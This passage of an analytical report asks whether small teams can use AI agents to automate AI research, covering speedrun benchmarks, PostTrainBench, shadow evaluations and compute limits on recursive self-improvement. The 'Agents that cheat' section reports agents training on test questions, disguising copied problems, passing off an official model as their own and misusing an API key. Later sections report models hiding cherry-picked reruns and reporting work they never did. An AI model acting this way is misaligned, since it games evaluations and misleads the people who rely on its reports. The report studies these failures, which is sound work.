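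The runs differed in compute as well as in access to other people's work. The two agents in May used about 14,000 GPU-hours between them, worth at least $42,000 at H100 prices, while GPT-5.5's best offline run used little more than 200. Still, a small team would normally have access to the leaderboard but not to 14,000 GPU-hours, so the offline results probably understate what it could do on a problem that others have already worked on. They may be a better guide to what it could do on a problem that nobody has worked on.

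The best offline result from Kimi K3, an open-weight model, is 2,930 steps. This equals the record that Opus 4.7 set three months earlier, in May, with internet access and far more computing power. But over those three months, the best public entry improved by another 330 steps. Agents now contribute to these contests, so it is hard to say how much of that progress is purely human. On the speedrun's better-known track, which measures training time, METR had counted four recent contributions credited to AI agents by April.

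The percentage of human progress that agents recover also depends heavily on the starting point. Prime Intellect itself cites NanoGPT-Bench, from the company Intology, where agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100s, also without internet, and recovered less than 10 per cent of five months of human progress. Fable 5's 81.7 per cent is a good result on one problem from one starting point, and there is no reason to expect the same percentage elsewhere.

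Agents have improved. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues) tested whether agents could reproduce speedrun records set by people. Even with hints, the best agents recovered only 46 per cent of the human speed-up.

### Recursive's three records

The startup Recursive has beaten existing records. Its June 2026 article, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, reports results for its automated research system on three benchmarks.

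| Benchmark | Measure | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| autoresearch | val_bpb after five minutes' training (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Time to reach a loss of 3.28 | 79.7 s | 77.5 s |
| SOL-ExecBench | Mean score on 235 GPU programs (1.0 is the estimated optimum) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The autoresearch result is the most interesting for small teams because Recursive's system was competing against volunteers. After Karpathy released his loop, volunteers set up autoresearch@home, where several dozen people and hundreds of their agents improve the recipe together. Recursive took the volunteers' best solution, removed some minor reward hacks and averaged its score over ten seeds to get the figure of 0.9372. Recursive's own system searched on H100s, and the company then moved the winning recipe to a B200, a newer GPU, to make it comparable with the public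 results.

Recursive's recipe lowered val_bpb by a further 2.8 per cent. An ordinary overnight run can gain about as much over Karpathy's original recipe, but Recursive was competing with a recipe that a community of volunteers had already improved. Recursive's recipe reached the quality of Karpathy's first overnight run about 1.3 times faster than the volunteers' best recipe did.

Recursive also started its system from a deliberately plain model. The system lowered val_bpb from 1.059 to 0.9344, again slightly better than the volunteers' result. The company concedes that this doesn't prove the system rediscovered the improvements independently, because its language models may have learned many public techniques, perhaps including the volunteers' own. The result does show that the system can assemble a competitive recipe without starting from a good one. As in Prime Intellect's runs, no single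 trick explains the gains, which came from many changes to the architecture, the optimizer and the training schedule.

The speedrun record is less impressive than its publicity suggests. Amazon's press release announced that Recursive's system "beat a two-year human leaderboard record", but the margin was 2.2 seconds, or 2.8 per cent. METR (2026) estimates, very roughly, that each further 1 per cent takes $2,500 of human labour, so Recursive's improvement would have cost about $7,000 if people had made it. METR made the estimate to measure what it calls an *expenditure horizon*, the budget above which people become more cost-effective than agents.

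Outsiders can't place Recursive's system on that scale, because the company disclosed neither the models it used nor how much computing the search took. They can check the solutions, since Recursive released artifacts from the runs, but they can't tell whether the system searches better than the volunteers' agents or just searched more. Investors already valued Recursive at $4.65 billion in May, so its results are weak evidence about what a group with a few thousand dollars could do.

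### Ten hours to train an assistant

Speedruns concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues a document well but often fails to answer a question in the right form. Developers turn it into a useful assistant through *post-training*, in which they train it further on good answers and reward it for correct ones. Post-training takes much less computing power than pretraining, so it is a more realistic target for small teams.

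Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, tested whether agents can post-train a language model on their own. Each agent received a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one test to improve on, a single H100 GPU for ten hours and internet access. It had to find its own data and write the training code. Four base models and seven tests gave 28 combinations. They compared the agents' models with the official assistants that Google, Alibaba's Qwen team and Hugging Face had made from the same base models.

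In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems on which the base model scored zero. The agent found a public dataset of programming exercises and wrote a filter to remove anything that resembled the test. Its first attempt at training, on 203,178 examples, timed out after nearly six hours. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and added a missing configuration file, and the trained model scored 28.7 per cent. With less than an hour left, the agent trained once more, on 30,000 examples, and the score rose to 37.3 per cent. The model calls cost $4.62 and the GPU less than $30.

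Rank and colleagues combined the seven tests into one score. The weight of each test is proportional to

w = 1 / (official assistants' score − base models' score),

so tests on which official post-training achieves little count for more. AIME, the school mathematics competition, counts three times as much as the test of function calling, which checks whether a model can write correct commands for other software.

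The base models scored 7.5 per cent. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised this to 23.2, while the official assistants scored 51.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released a little over four months before Opus 4.6, had scored only 9.9, so progress was fast. In the later conference version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent scored 27.9 per cent, just over half the official assistants' score.

Much of the improvement was easy to get. A base model often gives the right answer in the wrong format, and a little training fixes that. So does putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which raised the base models' score to 18.1 per cent without any training. The models Opus 4.6 trained beat that score only because of function calling, where they averaged 75.9 per cent and the prompted base models averaged 1.7. On the other six tests combined, Opus 4.6's models did slightly worse than the prompted ones,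 partly because Rank and colleagues gave any run caught cheating the base model's score.

The agents also used conventional methods. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and only the Claude agents ever followed it with reinforcement learning. Many stopped hours before the deadline. The choice of loop mattered for some models but not others. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 per cent in OpenAI's own Codex but 7.7 per cent in the open-source OpenCode, barely above the untrained models' score, while Opus 4.5 did equally well in OpenCode and Claude Code.

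In three cases an agent beat the official assistant:

- On function calling, GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89 per cent, against 67 for Google's version.
- An agent brought Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B to 91 per cent on the same test, against 84 for the official version, even though Hugging Face had trained its model for this kind of work.
- On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, an agent's version of Gemma-3-4B scored 33 per cent and Google's scored 31.

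The GPQA result is a difference of about nine questions out of 448, on a test where guessing gives 25 per cent, so it could be chance. The function-calling results are large, but Google and Hugging Face were using thousands of GPU-hours to build general assistants, while the agents could sacrifice everything else for one score. That is a limitation for anyone who wants a rival to a commercial chatbot, but it may not matter to someone who wants a small model to do one thing well.

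Academic groups have since tried to do better by giving the agents more structure. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that improved PostTrainBench results this way, including DataMaster, which searches through different ways of preparing the training data. RSI-Dojo generates practice tasks so that a model can learn post-training and rely less on the loop it runs in. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), an evolutionary search that tested its ideas on many GPUs in parallel found a post-training method that scored 69.4 per cent, against 48.0 for GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. That margin is much bigger than any of the speedrun gains, but it is over a standard baseline rather than a record that people had spent years improving.

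### Agents that cheat

Some PostTrainBench scores were unreliable because agents appeared to break the rules. The rules forbade agents to train on the test questions or to submit a model other than the one they had received, and a second AI agent checked each run's code for violations. Among the agents that Rank and colleagues added when they extended the evaluation, the second agent flagged 23 cases of contamination. Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, had 12 of these cases in 84 runs, including eight in its 12 runs on HumanEval.

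The simplest method was to download the test and train on it. MiniMax M2.5 repeated the GPQA questions ten times and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit to them. Other agents copied test problems into their scripts and called them synthetic examples. In one case, Opus 4.6 changed only the function names in the problems, adding "_custom" to them, which looks like an attempt to hide the copying. After repeated failures, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official assistant as its own work and noted in the code that it had done so.

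Some violations were less blatant. The function-calling test is on a public website under the label "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often treated it as legitimate training data. This happened with three of the four base models in its 12 function-calling runs. The same agent produced the 89 per cent score on that test. A flagged run gets the base model's score, so the judge must have cleared that run, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can miss violations.

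The same agent was given an OpenAI key and told to use it only for grading answers. Two and a half hours into a run, it noted that it was forbidden to generate training data with the key, but after several more hours of failed training, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the instruction was no longer in the text the model could see. A hobbyist who leaves an agent alone overnight with a paid account could run into the same problem, and would have no judge to check the code afterward.

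Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents cheat more because they are better at finding exploits. Their results are mixed on this. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6 per cent and had no violations in any run.

Better rules seem to reduce cheating. After tightening its test, Prime Intellect had another AI model audit every run each hour, and stopped the audits only after hundreds of reports had found no cheating. Its agents also had fewer ways to cheat, because they had no internet access and could not edit the checking program. Post-training is harder to protect because finding data on the internet is part of the job. Small teams that don't check for cheating will often believe false results, which makes their research less useful and so, in one sense, less dangerous. But they could also release a model that behaves quite differently from what its score suggests.

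### From a small model to a large one

Prime Intellect doubts that methods from this kind of speedrun would necessarily scale, or that anyone would use them in real training. Some methods lose their advantage as models grow, and Prime Intellect did not test its winning recipes on larger models. Karpathy still has the best evidence that an agent's improvements transfer to a larger model, but even the larger of his two models was tiny. The optimizer track is also limited because it counts steps rather than time, so a recipe can win with an optimizer that makes every step slower.

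The lack of new methods matters more for the question of danger. If agents mostly recombine published ideas, a small team that uses them is unlikely to find anything that a frontier lab couldn't find sooner with the same models and more GPUs. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, gives early evidence from a different evaluation that AI can't yet automate this work. Tuning a training recipe is part of AI research, but an agent that scores well on it can't necessarily replace a researcher.

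Yet the speedrun has already influenced much larger models. Muon, an optimizer developed in the contest, was later used to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, some 8,000 times as many as the model in Prime Intellect's test. One such discovery could speed up progress at the frontier more than thousands of small improvements to a training recipe. An agent would not need to make such discoveries often, and the runs are cheap enough for a great many people to try.

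## Can the same agents answer open-ended research questions?

A speedrun gives the agent a number to improve, so the agent doesn't have to decide whether the problem is worth studying or what would count as evidence. Many research questions have no such number. In an *open-ended task*, the agent must also decide what to test and what would count as an answer. Few people have tested agents on open-ended tasks, because an expert can need days to grade a single result.

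### Two questions from unpublished papers

The most direct test is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), by a team led from Princeton University with collaborators at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere. The team gave an agent the central question of each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. The agent didn't see the paper and couldn't look up the answer. One of the paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the result as a conference reviewer would. The team calls this a *shadow evaluation*.

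One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by adjusting the model's parameters. The other concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. Its accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm for such drops that works before anyone knows which of the new predictions are right.

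Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent loop. Each had six days, $3,000 of API credits, additional GPU credits, its own virtual computer and access to the open web. The agents could start subagents, check their remaining time and money, and send drafts to AI reviewers. People intervened three times: they patched a bug in OpenClaw, added the sixth day when the agents' first drafts were weak, and asked for more readable papers.

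Both graders rejected the results.

| Criterion | Personality paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired GPU machines that kept crashing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but only the OpenClaw bug required human help. The literature reviews impressed the graders, who also noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the graders' own early ideas. The personality agent found that training a model to adopt the style of misbehaving models did not make it misbehave, a small discovery that its grader thought was new.

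### What went wrong

The agents ran into trouble when their first ideas failed. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five recurring weaknesses. The first was poor judgment about what makes research convincing. For example, the personality agent measured whether a model had become more cheerful by counting words from a list of cheerful words. But it had trained the model on cheerful text, so the count could rise even if only the model's vocabulary had changed. The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Its grader, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". Both agents relied mainly on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets.

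They also responded unimaginatively to criticism. The AI reviewer built into the loop did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision, and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents answered by adding caveats and claiming less. Part of the problem was that fatal objections appeared in long lists of minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, noticed that each time the agent dropped a hypothesis, it was left with a smaller and duller one.

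The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within fourteen hours. A human researcher might then have started again, but the agent spent the remaining time, more than a hundred hours, refining a negative result. It could have asked a subagent with no memory of the failures to reconsider the problem, but the agents rarely used subagents this way.

Both agents managed their resources badly. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It spent just over a third of its API budget, and the TabPFN agent spent about 41 per cent, or roughly $1,230. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, soon after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. A small startup or a university group could have paid for either project, and a larger budget would not have helped, because both agents left most of their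 money unspent.

The fifth weakness was that the agents gradually stopped following instructions. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, which would have been grounds for NeurIPS to reject them without review. The team had also bought each agent one report from a commercial AI reviewer, but only one agent used it.

To check whether the model or the loop was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, this time with a loop that sent the agent back to work whenever it stopped early. The agent made the opposite budgeting mistake. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing the paper. It improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real dataset to test its ideas on, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new.

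### How much two papers can prove

Two failures are too few to estimate reliably how often agents would succeed. Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of 30 per cent for the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that were the true rate, two independent attempts would both fail 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). The reviews are more informative than the number of failures, because they show that neither paper came close to a weak acceptance.

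The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. This could have lowered a borderline paper's score by a point or two, but it is unlikely to explain these rejections, since anyone can check the page count or see that a few failed attempts don't prove something impossible. The agents' built-in reviewer, which had no competing paper of its own, also rejected every draft.

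In their essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), the Princeton researchers Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for thinking runaway recursive self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. They recruited collaborators who disagree with them, and they call the findings tentative.

A better loop might have helped. 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a news story from *Nature*, reports the view that stricter controls on the agent would solve some of the problems. A loop could easily enforce a page limit or a minimum period of exploration, but it is harder to see how it would supply a better idea. After some pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the loop. The model made sweeping changes based on single runs and did not fix the fundamental problems.

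A bigger concern is that better models have since replaced both models in the study. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the study with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Other researchers have already tested newer models than these, though mostly on narrower parts of research.

### Newer models on parts of the problem

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well models design experiments and learn from the results once someone has given them a problem. The model under test only proposed experiments, while a separate agent wrote the code and ran them. Human experts attempted the same eight tasks under the same conditions, with up to 40 hours of computing on one H100. The measure is a compute multiplier:

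multiplier = (GPU-hours the best expert needed to reach a score) / (GPU-hours the model needed to reach it).

A model that takes 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs, including their pay. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so a result from the summer can go out of date quickly.

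These tasks came with a score, but in a second version of four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn told the models only that a hidden score existed, not how it worked. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never attempted the harder version, and it might have slowed them down too. In almost every run, the models built their own tests to replace the missing score, and Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. The agents showed worse judgment than this in the shadow evaluations, but here a person had still chosen the problem and knew what a good answer would be.

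Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for inventions, meaning methods with at least one component that does not exist in the literature. They found none among 540 of the models' submissions and none among the experts' submissions, so 40 GPU-hours may be too little for anyone to invent much.

Owen gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol much more computing power, 3,000 GPU-hours each (about $9,000 at H100 prices), and directly asked them to invent a new post-training method. Owen compared their gains over a strong baseline with those of SDPO, a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's gains after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method achieved none. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints"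 but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its own reruns.

False reports are common when agents write papers. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to scientific papers, using unpublished research directions from scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 results met all the conditions the scientists had set. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. The agents in the shadow evaluations were more honest. Their subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case, perhaps because Kirgis and colleagues had told it to double-check.

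More recent models have not closed the gap. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (November 2026) tested five models on 25 machine-learning problems in which agents devise their own experiments and metrics, and all five fell below the target.

These studies disagree about which part of research judgment the models lack. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models found the right general directions but rarely the concrete approaches that researchers chose. Expert reviewers gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas matched no human paper, which suggests that these were not good ideas researchers had missed. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found roughly the reverse in political economy, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's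 published work but mostly failed to choose better questions. The difference could come from the fields or from how each test measures judgment.

### Papers that passed peer review

Two systems from small companies have nevertheless written papers that satisfied human reviewers who did not know the authors. Sakana AI submitted three manuscripts written by its AI Scientist-v2 for double-blind review at a workshop of ICLR 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana AI withdrew it, as agreed in advance.

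Zochi, from the startup Intology, did better. It produced a paper that, according to Intology, was accepted to the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. People helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the reviewers. The paper is also relevant to the question of danger because it describes an automated method for *jailbreaking*, or getting a language model to produce material that its maker has trained it to refuse. An agent can measure how often a jailbreak works, so this project probably had something close to a score.

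Acceptance is weak evidence of good research because reviewers often disagree. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS gave some of its submissions to two separate committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues' summary, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. Both figures can be true because committees reject most papers. If each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and they disagree on 25, the second rejects 12 or 13 of the 25 papers that the first accepted.

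Noise matters more when a developer can submit many papers. If each has a chance p of acceptance and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each paper a system writes has a one-in-ten chance of acceptance, the system has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted in 20 attempts. The company may not report the rejections. Sakana AI did disclose that it had submitted three papers, which makes its single acceptance easier to interpret. Workshops also usually have a lower bar than main conferences.

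The acceptances are consistent with the shadow evaluations, because an agent that is free to choose its topic can drop projects that fail, while the agents in the shadow evaluations had to answer one particular question. A small team doing its own research may also have that freedom. It could run fifty cheap projects and be satisfied with one good result, as long as someone can tell which one is good.

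### Using an AI judge as the score

If a model could reliably identify good results, its judgment could serve as the score that open-ended questions lack, and agents could work on those questions much as they work on speedruns. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgment on 92 pairs of AI-written proposals for AI safety research, asking models which proposal in each pair an experienced researcher had preferred.

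Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety had scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that one researcher had confidently scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agreed with these preferences 77 per cent of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, and the other models between about 41 per cent and a little under 60. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the standard error of Fable 5's score is about √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92), or 5 percentage points, so even the best model was only narrowly better than chance.

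Models that do well at other agent work did not always show good judgment here. Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, though both are among the leaders on general agent benchmarks.

But the researchers themselves agreed only 53 per cent of the time before discussing the proposals with one another, so the models may have failed partly because some of the questions have no clear answer. A more basic weakness was that swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability that a model gave to its preferred one by up to 25 percentage points.

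Agents seem only slightly better at ranking their own ideas. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six recent models seven new papers on language processing and asked them to propose and rank small follow-up experiments. Other agents then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last, with 45 minutes and one GPU for each. Three AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in non-obvious ways.

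The agents' top choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would. But Kanke found no evidence that they did better than the first experiment the agent had written down. The auditors were also AI models, and two of the three were among the models being tested, so it is uncertain how many of the 194 a human expert would value.

The low price makes this useful anyway. By Kanke's accounting, GPT-6.1 Sol proposed about 30 sound, valuable and new experiments for every $100. A knowledgeable person could read the proposals in an afternoon and pick the best.

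### When a person supplies the judgment

Even the best-resourced developers seem to rely on people to direct research. Kanke cites a METR assessment of agents inside four frontier labs. METR saw no sign that any of the labs let agents choose research priorities or decide how to spend money. Mirendil's lone researcher also made these decisions, while agents wrote the code.

One way to supply judgment is to turn a question into a score. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that designing and building each of their tasks took about 30 hours, or roughly $3,600 at their assumed expert rate of $119 an hour. Once someone has done this work, an agent can search for good answers at a few hundred dollars a run. But some questions are hard to score well. The personality agent's problem was the score it used, a count of cheerful words.

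Giving an agent the idea may not be enough. When Owen gave Fable 5 the full text of the SDPO paper, the agent still failed to match the paper's result. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training also failed to match it. A person may also have to help agents implement a difficult method and recognise why it isn't working.

In the shadow evaluations, a few sentences of advice from a supervisor at the right moment might have changed the results a lot. A supervisor could have told the TabPFN agent to use real data on the first day, or to return to one of the six approaches it had dropped. Nobody has tested this with these projects, and the supervisor would have to know the field. The AI reviewers had already made most of the criticisms, so the supervisor would need to recognize which ones were fatal. Former frontier-lab researchers and many academics could do that. A hobbyist who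 relies on agents because they lack this knowledge probably couldn't, and might not notice that anything was wrong.

A person who directs agents also becomes the slowest part of the process. Kapoor and Narayanan make this point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If agents can do a fraction f of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

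1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If agents do the engineering a hundred times faster, a project that was half engineering finishes about twice as fast, and one that was nine-tenths engineering finishes about nine times as fast. The remaining tenth has to include the time spent checking what the agents report, which could take a while, judging by Owen and Welleck's evidence. But for a small team with one good researcher, even a threefold gain would be like hiring two more researchers.

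## What do compute and access to the best models keep out of reach?

A small team can now rent research labour by the hour by using AI agents, but this doesn't add chips, and extra labour doesn't help much if experiments have to wait for the same GPU. The agents are also only as capable as the best model the team can get. The frontier labs have far more computing power than almost anyone else, and they use models that the public cannot rent.

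### What it costs to test an idea

An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, assuming it runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed. At that rate, one of autoresearch's five-minute runs uses about 10^17 operations. Training GPT-3 used roughly 2.5 million times as many, which would take the same GPU 24 years.

Researchers get around this by testing ideas on small models and extrapolating. Suppose a test needs only a thousandth of the final compute to be reliable. For a model like GPT-3, each test would take 3 × 10^20 operations and cost about $625 at $3 per GPU-hour. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which took around 7.5 × 10^24 operations if Magic's comparison is right, a test would cost about $16,000. A university group with $5,000 couldn't afford a single test for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It could pay for eight at GPT-3's scale, but some of those would have to be repeats to rule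 out luck.

Extrapolating from small experiments can also go wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) discusses a well-known case. In 2020, a team at OpenAI published rules for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training data. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind showed that these rules gave too little to data. Later work traced the mistake partly to the small size of OpenAI's test models. OpenAI's and DeepMind's rules perform about equally well within the range OpenAI tested, and diverge only in larger models. A team that could run only small experiments might never have noticed the problem.

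### Better algorithms may need bigger computers

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether most improvements work equally well at every scale. If they do, a small team can find them with little compute. The test started from an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which implies that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

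Both groups measure progress as a *compute-equivalent gain*. A new method has a gain of 10 if it needs only a tenth of the compute to match the old one. Researchers usually treat the gain as a single number, but Gundlach and colleagues let it depend on how much compute the developer has.

They first took a small Transformer, the type of model behind almost all current chatbots, and replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones. Most of the modern components gave less than a twofold gain. All the tested changes together, including the move to Transformers from an older design called the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with published estimates for better data and other untested changes, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

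Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains by training LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9 times at a fairly high loss to 29 times at a lower one. They then extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for training budgets in 2023.

| Source of improvement | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with Transformers | 352× |
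| Dividing compute better between model size and data | 3.7× |
| Improvements that work equally well at any size | 2.6× |
| All together | about 3,360× |

The first two sources account for 88 per cent of the total, measured in logarithms, and both depend on scale. For someone training with only 10^16 operations, progress over the whole period might have amounted to a factor of 20. That is less than the factor of 32 expected from a decade of Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips.

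The extrapolation is long, since the largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and GPT-3 has 175 billion. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. Ho and colleagues had also looked for gains that grow with scale and found the effect negligible, but they fitted a statistical model to other people's published results, which is weaker evidence on this point than even small controlled experiments.

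*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* expresses the consequences in two formulas. Let T be training compute, A the quality of the algorithms and C the resulting capability. The conventional model is C = A × T, so a better algorithm helps everyone by the same proportion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts it with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T.

Suppose a small team has T = 10, a lab has T = 1,000, and both use algorithms of quality A = 10. If someone raises A to 1,000, the lab's capability rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000. The team's stays at 100 because it doesn't have enough compute to use the better algorithm. Real capability probably falls somewhere between the results of the two formulas.

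Scale also affects which methods can be discovered. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could make small models worse and large ones better. An agent that keeps only the changes that improve a five-minute run would discard such a method.

### Can research labour replace compute?

A team short of compute could try to make up for it with more thought, for example by choosing its experiments more carefully. Economists analyse this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. Let Y be research output, K the compute available for experiments and L the labour of people and agents. Keep K fixed at 1. If labour and compute are hard to substitute, the formula might be

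Y = (0.5/K + 0.5/L)^-1.

With one unit of labour (L = 1), output is 1. With 100 units, it is 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98. An infinite number of agents would only double the team's output, to 1/0.5 = 2. With 100 units of labour, doubling compute would raise output from 1.98 to 3.92.

If the two are easier to substitute, a better formula might be

Y = K^0.5 × L^0.5.

A hundredfold rise in labour now gives ten times the output, and there is no ceiling.

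| Labour (compute fixed at 1) | Hard to substitute | Easier to substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

A hobbyist who goes from ten agents to a thousand gets 10 per cent more done under the first formula and ten times as much done under the second. Kwa applies the logic of the first formula to programming at Anthropic, though others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. If everything other than coding is a strict bottleneck, there is a limit to how much faster coding can raise output.

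These cases differ in the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0.5 in the first formula and 1 in the second. Fixed compute caps research output whenever σ is below 1. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute even more easily than in the second formula.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Researchers became more expensive relative to compute over those years. A lab that can easily replace one with the other should respond by buying much more compute per researcher, so σ can be estimated from the size of that response. The simplest version of the model gave a σ of 2.58, which means that labour can replace compute quite well.

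But frontier models also grew during this period, and so did the experiments needed to improve them. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of experiments near the frontier that a lab could afford:

E = x × (research compute) / (compute to train a frontier model).

Here x is the benefit of extrapolating from smaller runs. If tests at a thousandth of full scale are reliable, x is 1,000. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

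The data are not enough to tell which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no direct figures for research compute. They relied on one press report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that every lab, in every year, spent a third as much compute on research as on training. That assumption implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, which makes the second estimate especially fragile.

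How much a lack of compute limits a small team may depend on the team's goal. A team that wants a good small model can run full-size experiments on a modest budget, but a team that wants to improve frontier models needs experiments near the frontier, which get more expensive with each larger generation of models.

The value of σ also affects whether recursive self-improvement could run away on a fixed stock of chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithms of quality A improve at the rate

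dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ,

where F is research effort, θ is a constant, φ describes how the difficulty of finding ideas changes as algorithms improve, and λ describes how well researchers can work in parallel. If σ is above 1, growth explodes when φ + λ > 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, it explodes only when φ > 1, meaning that every advance makes the next proportional advance easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any help from AI.

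People can be the bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a team of L people who can hand a share α of their tasks to AI. Even with unlimited compute, the team's research capacity cannot exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)),

where σ now measures how easily one task can replace another. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 100 times what the people could do alone. Few small teams would get near it because a second limit is much lower. Capacity also cannot exceed L + X, where X is the labour that the team's computing budget can supply. One person who can afford the equivalent of five artificial colleagues gets, at most, the output of six people.

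### The models that labs keep to themselves

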